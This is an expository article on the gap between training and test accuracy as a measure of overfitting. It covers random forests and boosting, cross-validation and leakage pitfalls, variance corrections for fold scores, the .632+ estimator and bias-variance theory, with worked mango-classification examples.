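# The gap between training and test accuracy as a measure of overfitting, and how ensembles change it

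## Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a photograph to one of ten kinds of object. A learning algorithm builds the rule from examples already labelled with the correct class. Training accuracy is the share of these examples that the finished classifier gets right. It is higher than the accuracy on new examples for nearly every classifier, and some methods reach 100 per cent almost regardless of how they do elsewhere. Practitioners therefore hold back some labelled examples, build the classifier without them, and then measure its accuracy on them, which is called test accuracy. The difference between training and test accuracy is the generalisation gap. Many people read it as the amount of overfitting, the extent to which a classifier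 has fitted chance features of its examples that will not recur.

A classifier is built from the examples in a training set and tested on held-back examples, which form the test set. Accuracy is the share of examples it labels correctly, and error is the share it labels incorrectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from two numbers, its colour and its softness. Suppose the shopper has tasted 500 mangoes, trains a classifier on 400 of them and keeps 100 for testing. The classifier labels 380 of the 400 correctly, a training accuracy of 95 per cent, and 86 of the 100, a test accuracy of 86 per cent. The gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, here 9 percentage points ("points" from now on). Statisticians more often subtract training error from test error, which gives the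 same result (14 minus 5).

Training accuracy runs high because the statistician uses the training set twice, once to construct the rule and once to test it. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) give this standard reason in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, and they also explain it geometrically. A training example is at distance zero from the training set, a new example is some distance away, and error tends to grow with that distance.

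The shopper cares about accuracy on every mango the market might ever sell. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the corresponding error, the true risk, as the probability that the classifier gets a randomly picked instance wrong. This definition assumes that the old and new examples are independent draws from one distribution. Nobody can compute the true risk directly, so the 86 per cent is an estimate of accuracy on the whole population. Theorists define the gap using accuracy on the whole population, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) objects to defining it by the test score, because doing so can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and a change in the distribution. The objection is fair, but we can calculate only the test-set version, so "gap" here means that version. "Measuring the gap reliably" covers how far to trust it.

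The gap can be negative. The course slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* show two models of the same kind of data, one too simple (training error 12 per cent, test error 10) and one appropriate (8 and 6). Both have a gap of minus 2 points, but the appropriate model is 4 points better on new data. With small samples, a negative gap may be due to chance. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows that it can also have other causes, using a deliberately artificial problem of predicting a number, where one input coordinate carries the signal and many others carry only noise. With a single training example, 1,000 noise coordinates and a signal with 100 times the variance of any one of them, the paper's formulas give the best predictor proportional to that example a squared error of about 0.09 on new data and 81 on the example itself, on a scale where always predicting zero has an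 error of 1 on both. Classifiers in ordinary use seldom behave like this, but the case shows that a good model need not fit its training data well.

### Four kinds of classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With two features, the boundary is a straight line, and the classifier labels mangoes on one side good and those on the other side bad. With more features, the boundary is a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space. Training means choosing the weights and the threshold. The data are linearly separable if some flat boundary puts every example on its correct side. Mangoes may well not be linearly separable. If the good ones are neither rock hard nor mushy, they occupy a strip in the middle of the chart, and no single line can separate them from the bad ones on both sides.

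A decision tree predicts by applying a series of threshold tests, each on one feature. Buschjäger and Morik (2021) describe the usual way to grow one in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*. The algorithm starts with all the training examples in one group and splits it with the test, such as "softness at most 0.4", that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed in their labels. It splits each new group the same way, stopping when a group contains only one class or the tree reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of final groups, called leaves. The tests lead a new example to one leaf, where the training labels determine its prediction. On the mango chart the leaves are rectangles, so two cuts on softness are enough to isolate the middle strip. A tree with no size limit can keep splitting until it fits every training example, unless two examples have identical features and different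 labels.

A random forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the predictions of many others, called its members. Its members are decision trees, often a few hundred. To grow each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample, which has as many examples as the training set but is picked at random with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. For a large training set, each sample contains about 63.2 per cent of the distinct examples. At each split, the algorithm also considers only a few randomly chosen features. These two sources of randomness make the trees differ, and the forest gives each tree equal weight in its prediction. Even so, forests often reach 100 per cent training accuracy, for reasons given in "Why random forests reach 100 per cent training accuracy".

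Boosting also builds an ensemble, usually of small trees, but it fits them in sequence, each one correcting the errors of those before it, for tens or thousands of rounds. AdaBoost, the classic version, raises the weight of the examples that the latest tree got wrong, so that they have more influence on the next tree. Trees with lower weighted error count for more in the final vote. In gradient boosting, the version behind most current software, each new tree fits the error that remains after the trees so far. A forest's trees can be grown in any order or all at once, but each boosted tree depends on the earlier ones. Extra rounds of boosting keep improving the fit to the training set, often until no training errors are left.

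### Capacity and the noise rate

These methods differ in how much they can fit, even when the labels follow no pattern. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe capacity as, roughly, the flexibility of a class of models in fitting any possible training sample. If three mangoes on the chart do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate the good from the bad however they are labelled. Any four mangoes have at least one labelling that no straight line can separate. A large enough decision tree can match any labelling of any number of distinct mangoes. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor measure of capacity. For example, the family of sine curves whose only parameter is frequency has infinite capacity by the standard measure.

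In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks on a standard set of images after replacing the training labels with random ones, an experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but failed on the test images, since there was no real relationship between images and labels to learn. With ten equally common classes, a perfect fit to random labels gives a gap of about 90 percentage points. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on both training and test images. So any high-capacity method can have a large gap, and whether it does depends on the data.

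The noise rate matters more here than any other feature of the data. Suppose a true rule exists for telling good mangoes from bad, but 10 per cent of the labels, chosen at random in both the training and test sets, are wrong. The true rule's predictions would still differ from a tenth of the labels. The noise rate, which statisticians call the Bayes error, is therefore 10 per cent, and the best accuracy any classifier can expect on new data is 90 per cent. The true rule scores about 90 per cent on both sets, so it has no gap. For real data the noise rate is almost always unknown.

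A model that interpolates fits every training label, including the wrong ones, so its training accuracy is 100 per cent. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, its accuracy on the population cannot exceed 90 per cent, so the gap is at least 10 points however much training data it has. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the general inequality that an interpolating model has a gap of at least *q* when the noise rate is *q*.

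How much more than *q* depends on the model. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training example, so it interpolates by construction. Given plenty of data, the neighbour has practically the same true class as the new mango, and the copied label disagrees with the new one when the assistant got exactly one of the two wrong. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, close to the "roughly twice the Bayes error" that Ranade and Sahai quote for this rule. The gap is 18 points. Of these, 10 are training accuracy above the attainable 90 per cent, which does no harm to anybody, and 8 are test accuracy below it. The same split works for any classifier:

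gap = (training accuracy − best achievable accuracy) + (best achievable accuracy − test accuracy)

Only the second bracket costs anything on new data. It is the excess error, the part that a better model could remove.

A simulation by Efron and Tibshirani shows that most of a large gap can be unavoidable. They drew training sets of 20 examples from two equally likely classes, with two normally distributed features and class centres one standard deviation apart. The nearest-neighbour rule made no training errors and was wrong on 41.8 per cent of new cases on average, a gap of 41.8 points. The classes overlap so much that even the ideal boundary is wrong 30.9 per cent of the time, a figure that follows from the normal curve. About three quarters of the gap is therefore unavoidable for any model that makes no training errors, and the remaining 10.9 points are excess error. A linear classifier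 on the same problem was wrong 35.7 per cent of the time, an excess of 4.8 points.

### Two meanings of "overfitting"

Efron and Tibshirani measured overfitting by the gap itself, an estimate of the error on new data minus the training error. They call nearest-neighbour rules highly overfit by this measure. They also put the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the gap the model would have if the features were unrelated to the labels. The nearest-neighbour rule averaged 0.85 on this scale in the simulation just described. The scale does not adjust for the noise rate, however, so an interpolating model with the lowest possible error of 30.9 per cent would still score about 0.62.

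*Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise* (2022) reports that the common measure of overfitting in practice is training accuracy minus accuracy on a validation set, which is held-out data, separate from the test set, used to choose a model's settings. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) finds that the literature gives no formal cut-off for how large the difference must be before a model counts as overfitted. It argues that overfitting is a matter of degree, though teachers and researchers tend to present it as a yes or no.

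Buschjäger and Morik define overfitting differently. In their paper, a model overfits when its test error first falls and then rises as the model grows more complex. They explicitly say that a difference between training and test error is not enough. Overfitting in this sense is a loss of accuracy that a smaller model would have avoided. On a data set called EEG, a single decision tree's training error went towards zero as they allowed it more leaves, while its test error never started to rise, though it stayed far above a forest's. The tree had a gap between training and test error, but by their definition it did not overfit.

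The two usages get mixed up even in careful work. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, objects to the phrase "benign overfitting", which theorists apply to models that interpolate noisy data and still predict well. She cites Efron and Tibshirani's definition and concludes that overfitting can never be benign, since the word already implies that prediction suffers. She is right that the theorists are using "overfitting" to mean interpolation, but the definition does not support her conclusion. With a tenth of the labels wrong, an interpolating model with 89.5 per cent test accuracy has a gap of 10.5 points. That is a good deal of overfitting by Efron and Tibshirani's subtraction, yet the model's test accuracy is only half a point below the best possible. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the more practical view that the gap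 matters only insofar as it prevents lower error on new data.

Two invented models show how the usages can differ. Each is trained at three levels of capacity on data with a 10 per cent noise rate.

| Model | Capacity | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | low | 87% | 86% | 1 |
| Single tree | medium | 89% | 87% | 2 |
| Single tree | high | 91% | 84% | 7 |
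| Forest | low | 88% | 86% | 2 |
| Forest | medium | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| Forest | high | 100% | 89% | 11 |

At high capacity, the forest is more overfitted than the tree as measured by the gap between training and test accuracy, which is 11 points for the forest and 7 for the tree. If the measure is falling test accuracy, only the tree has overfitted, because it lost 3 points between medium and high capacity while the forest was still gaining. The forest's test accuracy is also 5 points higher than the tree's. Ten of the 11 points in the forest's gap are training accuracy above the attainable 90 per cent, whereas the tree's gap consists of 1 point above that level and 6 below.

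The two high-capacity rows alone show the gaps but not the tree's decline. Detecting the decline requires training the same method at several levels of capacity and scoring each version on the same held-out data, as in the other rows.

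## Measuring the gap reliably

Test accuracy, and therefore the gap, depends on which examples happen to land in the test set. Doing a step in the wrong order can also let the test examples influence the model. Either problem can shift a model's gap by more than the gaps differ between the models being compared.

### The procedure

The standard method is cross-validation. The analyst divides the labelled examples into equal parts called folds, usually five or ten, and trains the classifier once per fold, each time leaving that fold out and testing on it. Every example serves as a test example exactly once. The steps are:

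1. Decide what counts as one independent case, and remove duplicates. If a patient contributed several records, keep them together in every later step.
2. Divide the cases at random into five folds, with about the same share of each class in each fold (stratification).
3. Set one fold aside as the test set. On the other four, work out everything that depends on data, such as the averages that fill in missing values, the scaling and selection of features, and the model's settings. Then train the model on those four folds.
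4. Score the model on its training folds and on the test fold, and subtract.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each of the other folds as the test set. Then shuffle the cases with a new random seed and start again from step 2, at least five times in all.
6. Report the mean training accuracy, test accuracy and gap, their spread over folds and seeds, and the number of independent cases.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the rule behind step 3, which is to fit every operation on the training part, choose between versions, if needed, on a validation part inside it, and use the test fold only for applying the result. A fixed conversion, such as grams to ounces, can come before the split because it doesn't depend on the data, but scaling each feature by its average must come after, because the average would otherwise include the test cases. For step 1,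 they advise choosing as the unit whatever will be new when the classifier is in use. If a hospital will apply it to new patients, the unit is the patient, however many scans each one has.

Choosing the model's settings requires separate held-out data. The analyst splits the four training folds again, compares the candidate settings on these inner folds, and retrains on all four with the best settings. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 12 candidate settings, this nested cross-validation takes 5 × (5 × 12 + 1) = 305 training runs. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts the inner search as part of the learning algorithm. The outer test score should reflect any poor settings the search picks because it overfitted the inner folds.

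If step 3 adds synthetic examples to balance the classes, the training score should still use only the original records, because the test fold contains no synthetic examples.

A teaching example by Baygin and colleagues shows why one split is not enough to measure the gap reliably. They compare 20 random splits of a small data set, each with 18 test cases, with 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation. Test accuracy ranges from 77.8 to 94.4 per cent across the single splits, but only from 85.8 to 90.8 per cent across the repetitions of cross-validation. With a training accuracy of 95 per cent, the gap from a single split could range from 0.6 to 17.2 points.

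### Tuning on the test set

Suppose the mango shopper tries 20 settings of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 86 per cent, scores each on the same 100 test mangoes and keeps the one that scores highest. The scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If they varied independently, the highest would be on average 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy, at about 92.5 per cent. With a training accuracy of 95 per cent, the gap would look like 2.5 points when it is really 9.

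Classifiers with similar settings tend to get the same mangoes wrong, so the real inflation is smaller. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 3 points. Either way, the chosen classifier is no better on the rest of the market's mangoes.

A training script can select a model using the test set without this being obvious. *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning* describes a published program for predicting metabolic pathways that tested its model on the test set after every pass through the training data. The published figures came from the pass with the best test score.

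Test labels can also leak into training before any model is fitted, when the analyst selects features. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 60 randomly labelled cases and 10,000 features of pure noise, where no classifier can beat 50 per cent on new data. Choosing the features that correlate best with the labels over all 60 cases, then running cross-validation, gives a test accuracy of 93.3 per cent. Choosing them afresh inside each training part gives 51.7 per cent. If training accuracy is perfect, the gap is only 6.7 points with the first method, against 48.3 with the second. The first method understates the gap because the labels of every test case helped to choose the features, even though the folds themselves were correct.

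### How much of a gap is chance

A test score is a proportion, so it has the usual standard error of a proportion. For a classifier with accuracy *a* and a test set of *m* independent cases,

standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *m*)

The shopper's test accuracy of 86 per cent on 100 mangoes has a standard error of 3.5 points. Training accuracy is a count over known examples, so nearly all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the test accuracy. The shopper's 9-point gap could easily be anywhere from 2 to 16 points if measured on every mango in the market.

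| Independent test cases | Standard error at 85% accuracy (points) | Standard error at 97% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 114 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 569 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The row for 114 cases is based on a data set of 569 breast tumours. *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting* (Mohammad, 2025) reports a gap of 2.3 points for a random forest and 0.9 for a linear classifier on these data, both with about 97 per cent test accuracy. With five folds, each holds about 114 tumours, so one tumour changes a fold's accuracy by 0.9 points, and the standard error of that accuracy is 1.6 points. Testing both classifiers on the same tumours cancels some of the random error, and the rest depends on how many tumours they disagree about. If they disagree about four, the standard error of the difference is about √4/114, or 1.8 points. The two gaps differ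 by only 1.4 points, so one split is not enough to tell them apart.

Using all five folds lowers the standard error of each test accuracy to about 0.7 points, because all 569 tumours then serve as test cases. Repeating the procedure with new seeds averages over different splits but adds no tumours. Mohammad's spreads of 0.6 and 0.4 points around the two gaps are standard deviations over five seeds, so they measure how much the result depends on the shuffle. A new sample of 569 tumours could change the result more.

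The formula also assumes independent cases. When several records come from one person, Baygin and colleagues calculate an effective sample size by dividing the number of records by 1 + (*m̄* − 1)ρ, where *m̄* is the number of records per person and ρ is the correlation between records of the same person. For 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is about 48. At 97 per cent accuracy, the standard error is then 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for 600 independent segments.

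### Why tests on fold scores overstate certainty

Five folds and five seeds produce 25 test scores per model. The 25 differences between two models are not independent, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their examples and each new seed tests on the same cases again. An ordinary paired t-test treats them as independent, and so does the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Mohammad used on scores across seeds and folds.

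Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, objected that most such tests ignore the variation due to the choice of training set, and they proposed a correction. Let σ² be the variance of the score from one split, *r* the correlation between the scores from two splits, and *K* the number of splits. The mean of the *K* scores has variance σ²(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. The analyst cannot see σ², only the sample variance *S*² among the scores, and its expected value is (1 − *r*)σ², because correlated scores lie closer together. Dividing one by the other gives the factor that turns *S*² into the variance of the mean:

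1/*K* + *r*/(1 − *r*)

The ordinary test sets *r* to zero and uses 1/*K* alone, so it underestimates the variance whenever *r* is positive. Nobody can measure *r* well from one data set. Nadeau and Bengio approximated it by the share of the data in the test part, and *r*/(1 − *r*) then becomes the ratio of test cases to training cases:

corrected variance = (1/*K* + test size/training size) × *S*²

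If one model beats another by an average of 1 point over 25 splits, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ordinary standard error is 2/√25 = 0.4 points. This gives a *t* of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.02. With five folds, the test set is 1/4 the size of the training set, so the corrected standard error is 2 × √(0.04 + 0.25), or 1.08 points. Now *t* is 0.93 and the p-value is about 0.36, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

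Repeating the experiment with more seeds makes the ordinary test worse, because its standard error shrinks towards zero even though the data set stays the same size. The corrected test's standard error cannot fall below half the standard deviation with five folds, or a third of it with ten.

| Design | Number of scores | Corrected standard error ÷ ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Five folds, one seed | 5 | 1.5 |
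| Ten folds, one seed | 10 | 1.5 |
| Five folds, five seeds | 25 | 2.7 |
| Ten folds, 20 seeds | 200 | 4.8 |

The last row is the design in *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study of predicting cognition from brain data.

The correction is an approximation. Eve and colleagues restate a result of Nadeau and Bengio that, in general, no estimate of this variance built from linear or quadratic terms in the individual test losses is unbiased. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) works out *r* for another kind of test that rotates through folds, and finds that the correction overstates the variance in many cases. For a difference between two gaps, the correction probably understates the variance, because the approximation concerns test scores, and training scores from overlapping folds should be much more strongly correlated.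 Applying the test to the difference in test accuracy is safer, and that is also the difference that matters on new data.

Running many splits is still worthwhile, provided that the analyst does not count each one as a new experiment. Under the approximation, when 20 per cent of the data is used for testing, splits after the fifth add little, and even endless repetition cuts the variance only fivefold. But when Eve and colleagues checked this on real data sets large enough to reveal each estimate's error, 20 splits reduced the noise from the finite test set as much as making the test set up to about 11 times larger would have.

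### Duplicated and leaked records

A classifier gives an exact copy of a training example the same prediction as the original. Its accuracy on copies is therefore its training accuracy, and copies in the test set pull the two scores together. If a fraction *d* of the test records have a copy in the training part, then roughly

measured gap = (1 − *d*) × gap on new records

A heart disease dataset with 1,025 rows, downloaded about 386,000 times from the data-sharing site Kaggle, shows how large *d* can be. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, matched its rows against the original files and found only 302 different patients, all from Cleveland. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page lists 303 cases, the number of patients in its Cleveland file. The extra case is probably a repeat too, since *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized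 neural networks* reports one pair of identical rows in a 303-row version.

Each patient appears 3.4 times on average. With five folds, if a patient has three rows, the chance that the other two fall in the same fold as a given test row is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. So *d*, the share of test rows with a copy in the training folds, is about 0.96, and a classifier with a gap of 15 points on new patients would show a gap of 0.6 points.

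*The Efficacy of Machine-Learning-Supported Smart System for Heart Disease Prediction* (Absar, Das and colleagues, 2022) took the file for the combined records of four sites and held out 30 per cent of the rows for testing. It reported test accuracies of 100 per cent for a nearest-neighbour classifier and for AdaBoost, 99.0 for a random forest and 96.1 for a single tree. A test accuracy of 100 per cent rules out any positive gap. The paper's forest scored 93.4 per cent on the 303-row version, but outliers had also been removed from that version, so the two forest scores are not directly comparable. Mohammad's heart disease data also have 1,025 rows and the same 13 features, so the small gaps reported for them need the same caution.

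Removing exact copies may not be enough. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* compares the same classifiers on the same brain scans, with and without overlap between the training and test parts. Removing the overlap lowered the test accuracy of the simpler models, which kept their image features fixed, by 3.3 to 7.8 points. Their accuracy fell by 3.9 to 9.6 points on images with a copy in the training folds, and by 2.3 to 6.9 points on images that shared only a patient with those folds. On images with neither link, the average change was close to zero. The overlap therefore very likely caused the drop.

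File names don't reliably identify duplicate recordings. *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* searches for duplicates by comparing fingerprints computed from the recordings. Without this check, several networks reached 100 per cent accuracy.

Analysts can also create near-copies themselves. When one class is rare, they often use SMOTE, which creates extra examples of that class by interpolating between real ones. If they do this before the split, some of the synthetic training examples nearly match test examples. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, suspected that this mistake explained a published accuracy of 99 per cent for predicting heart disease from a health survey. They rebuilt the workflow on about 307,000 survey records, then reran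 it with the split before SMOTE.

| Classifier | Test accuracy, resampling before the split | Test accuracy, split first |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 92% | 77% |
| Random forest | 95% | 84% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 87% |
| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 85% | 68% |

Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop. Resampling before the split also changes the test set, which then contains far more heart disease cases than the survey did. The version examined deletes examples whose neighbours have a different label, and a test set should keep these hard cases.

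### When one class is rare

About 8 per cent of the people in that survey had heart disease. A rule that predicts no heart disease for everyone would score about 92 per cent on the untouched test set, higher than any of the four properly tested classifiers. Accuracy counts every case equally, so when one class is rare it mostly measures performance on the common one.

In the card fraud data set that Mohammad used, 0.172 per cent of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent. A model that never predicts fraud is useless, but its accuracy is 99.83 per cent on both the training and test sets, so its gap is zero.

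The opposite failure is just as hard to see. Suppose a model memorises every fraud in its training set, recognises none of the new ones and never raises a false alarm. It has learned nothing useful about fraud, but its training accuracy is 100 per cent and its test accuracy is 99.83 per cent, so the gap is only 0.17 points.

The remedy is to compute the gap on a measure of performance on the rare class, such as recall or precision. Recall is the share of actual frauds that the model flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are actual frauds. The memorising model has a recall of 100 per cent in training and zero in testing, a gap of 100 points. The sampling error in recall depends on the number of frauds, not the total number of transactions. Mohammad used a tenth of the data in three folds to save time, which leaves about 16 frauds in each test fold. At a recall of 80 per cent,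 the standard error on one fold is 10 points.

Adding a published gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the sum is a quick check on the gap. Mohammad reports a test accuracy of 99.94 per cent and a gap of 0.12 points for one boosted model on the fraud data. That would require a training accuracy of 100.06 per cent, and rounding cannot explain the excess.

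### The relative overfitting rate

A 9-point gap means more when a classifier that learned nothing would have a gap of 13 points than when it would have one of 43. Efron and Tibshirani's relative overfitting rate, the scale from 0 to 1 on which the nearest-neighbour rule averaged 0.85, makes this adjustment:

*R* = (test error − training error) / (no-information error − training error)

The no-information error is the error that the classifier would make if labels had nothing to do with inputs. To estimate it, Efron and Tibshirani match every prediction on the training set with every training label, including the labels of other examples. For two classes, let *p* be the share of labels in one class and *q* the share of predictions in that class. Then

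no-information error = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

Take the shopper's classifier, with a training error of 5 per cent and a test error of 14. Suppose 60 per cent of the training mangoes are good and the classifier calls 59 per cent of them good. The no-information error is 0.6 × 0.41 + 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.482, so

*R* = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.482 − 0.05) = 0.21

The gap is about a fifth of what it would be if colour and softness were no help. If 90 per cent of the mangoes are good and the classifier calls 90 per cent good, with the same training and test errors, the no-information error falls to 0.18 and *R* rises to 0.09/0.13, or 0.69. The gap is still 9 points, but it is now more than two-thirds of what it would be if colour and softness were no help.

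The rate also shows overfitting in the model that memorised its frauds. Its training error is zero, its test error is 0.172 per cent and its no-information error is about 0.343 per cent, so *R* is 0.5. For the model that never predicts fraud, the no-information error equals the training error, so the formula divides zero by zero. Efron and Tibshirani set *R* to zero in such cases, so a rate of zero does not guarantee a useful classifier.

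They devised the rate to improve estimates of test error from small samples. They start with a bootstrap error, for which they draw 50 bootstrap samples, train a classifier on each, and test each example only with the classifiers whose samples missed it, as in a forest's out-of-bag accuracy. Each classifier learns from fewer distinct examples than one trained on the full sample, so the bootstrap error comes out too high. Efron's earlier ".632" estimate, named for the share of the original examples that appear in a bootstrap sample, compensated by adding 0.632 times the bootstrap error to 0.368 times the training error.

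That mixture breaks down for interpolating models. If the labels of two equally common classes are random, every classifier has a true error of 50 per cent. The nearest-neighbour rule has a training error of zero, so the .632 estimate is 0.632 × 50, or 31.6 per cent, and a useless classifier appears to work. The ".632+" estimate lets the weight depend on the overfitting rate:

.632+ error = (1 − *w*) × training error + *w* × bootstrap error, where *w* = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368*R*)

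When *R* is 0 the weight is 0.632, as before. When *R* is 1 the weight is 1 and the estimate does not use the training error, so it is correctly 50 per cent for random labels.

The earlier simulation with 20 training examples compares the estimates for the nearest-neighbour rule. The rule's training error is zero, so each estimate of its test error is also an estimate of the gap. The last column gives how far each estimate typically was from the true value (the root mean squared error) over 200 simulated training sets.

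| Method | Average estimate | Typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 41.8% | – |
| .632 | 26.8% | 16.2 |
| .632+ | 38.0% | 9.9 |
| Bootstrap error alone | 42.4% | 9.5 |
| Cross-validation, leaving out one example at a time | 41.9% | 12.3 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, ten random divisions | 42.0% | 11.0 |

The old .632 estimate understates the gap by 15 points. Cross-validation is right on average but varies more from sample to sample than .632+, whose estimate is about 4 points too low. The bootstrap error alone did slightly better here.

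Across Efron and Tibshirani's 24 experiments, the typical miss of .632+ was a median of 0.78 times that of leave-one-out cross-validation. Some of that advantage comes from a cap that stops the estimate from exceeding the no-information error, which helps most when there is no signal to find. The training sets were also small, with 14 to 100 examples, and those drawn from real data were deliberately kept small. With enough data, training on somewhat fewer examples gives almost the same error, so .632+ has little bias to correct.

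## What the gap says about bias and variance

Textbooks often teach that a large gap means high variance, and that low accuracy with a small gap means high bias. This rule is roughly right when the test examples closely resemble the training examples, but it can fail badly when they don't. The reasons are easiest to see in models that predict a number, because squared error splits exactly into bias and variance, whereas accuracy does not.

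### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the mango shopper gives each mango a taste score instead of calling it good or bad. Mangoes of the same colour and softness still differ in taste, so each score is *f*, the average for that kind of mango, plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². Much of this theory, including Rosset and Tibshirani's *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017), assumes that σ² is the same for every kind of mango.

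A model trained on one sample of mangoes makes some prediction for a new mango, and a model trained on another sample would make a different one. Averaged over all the samples the shopper might have bought, the error for a given kind of mango is

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

The bias is the average prediction minus *f*, and the variance measures how far predictions spread around their own average. If the true average score is 7, the noise variance is 1, and the predictions average 6 with a variance of 0.5, then the bias is −1 and the expected squared error is (−1)² + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. A better model can reduce the bias and the variance but not the noise.

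The *k*-nearest-neighbour method illustrates both bias and variance. It predicts the mean score of the *k* training mangoes most similar to the new one. With *k* = 1, it copies the score of the most similar mango and is at its most flexible. With *k* equal to the size of the training set, it predicts the overall mean for every mango. Each prediction averages *k* independent noise terms, so its variance due to noise is σ²/*k*. The bias depends on how much the neighbours differ from the new mango.

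### When the test inputs repeat the training inputs

Suppose that for each mango in the training set the shopper could find a second one of exactly the same colour and softness, and taste that too. The test set then has the same inputs as the training set but fresh scores. For one of these mangoes, let *y* be the old score, *y*′ the new one and *ŷ* the model's prediction. The test error minus the training error is

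(*y*′ − *ŷ*)² − (*y* − *ŷ*)² = *y*′² − *y*² − 2*y*′*ŷ* + 2*yŷ*

The two scores come from the same distribution, so *y*′² and *y*² cancel on average. The new score played no part in training, so the average of *y*′*ŷ* is just the average score times the average prediction. What remains is twice the average of *yŷ* minus twice the product of the two averages, which is twice the covariance of the old score and the prediction. Averaging over the *n* training examples gives

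expected gap = (2/*n*) × sum of Cov(*yᵢ*, *ŷᵢ*)

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, called the expected gap the optimism of the training error. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) note in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the formula holds for any way of fitting a model.

The covariance measures self-influence, the effect of an example's own label on its prediction. With *k* nearest neighbours, each training mango is its own closest neighbour, so its score is one of the *k* scores in the average. If the shopper scores a mango one point too high, its prediction rises by a full point when *k* = 1 and by a tenth of a point when *k* = 10. The other scores are independent of this one, so the covariance is σ²/*k* and the expected gap is 2σ²/*k*.

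The next table shows this calculation for 100 training mangoes. *B* is the average squared bias at the training inputs, which is zero for *k* = 1 and usually grows with *k*.

| *k* | Training error | Error on new scores, same inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| 10 | *B* + 0.9σ² | *B* + 1.1σ² | 0.2σ² |
| 100 | *B* + 0.99σ² | *B* + 1.01σ² | 0.02σ² |

Bias adds the same amount to training and test error, so it cancels in the gap. The model with *k* = 100 ignores colour and softness. If that gives it a squared bias of 4σ², its training error is 4.99σ² and its test error is 5.01σ². It predicts poorly, yet its gap is only 0.02σ², so a small gap is not evidence that a model fits well.

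The textbook rule does hold for variance in this setting. For *k* nearest neighbours, the gap is exactly twice the variance. The gap is also exactly twice the variance in ordinary linear regression, where Rosset and Tibshirani give it as 2σ²*p*/*n* for *p* fitted weights.

### When the inputs are new

A shopper who measures colour and softness finely will almost never see the same pair of numbers twice. For new inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani show that two more terms enter:

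gap on new inputs = gap on the same inputs + excess bias + excess variance

Excess bias is the average squared bias at new inputs minus the average at the training inputs, and excess variance is the same difference for variance. Bias no longer cancels, because a model can be nearly unbiased at the training inputs and badly biased between them.

For ordinary linear regression, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that neither the extra bias nor the extra variance can be negative. The extra variance alone can be very large. When the true relationship is linear and the *d* features are normally distributed, Patil and colleagues give the gap as σ²(*d*/*n* + *d*/(*n* − *d* − 1)). With 100 training examples, this gap compares with the same-input gap as follows.

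| Features | Gap on the same inputs | Gap on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04σ² | 0.04σ² |
| 50 | 1.0σ² | 1.5σ² |
| 90 | 1.8σ² | 10.9σ² |

The distinction hardly matters with two features, but with 90 the same-input formula understates the gap by a factor of six. Excess variance can also be negative, as Rosset and Tibshirani find for ridge regression with a heavy penalty on large weights.

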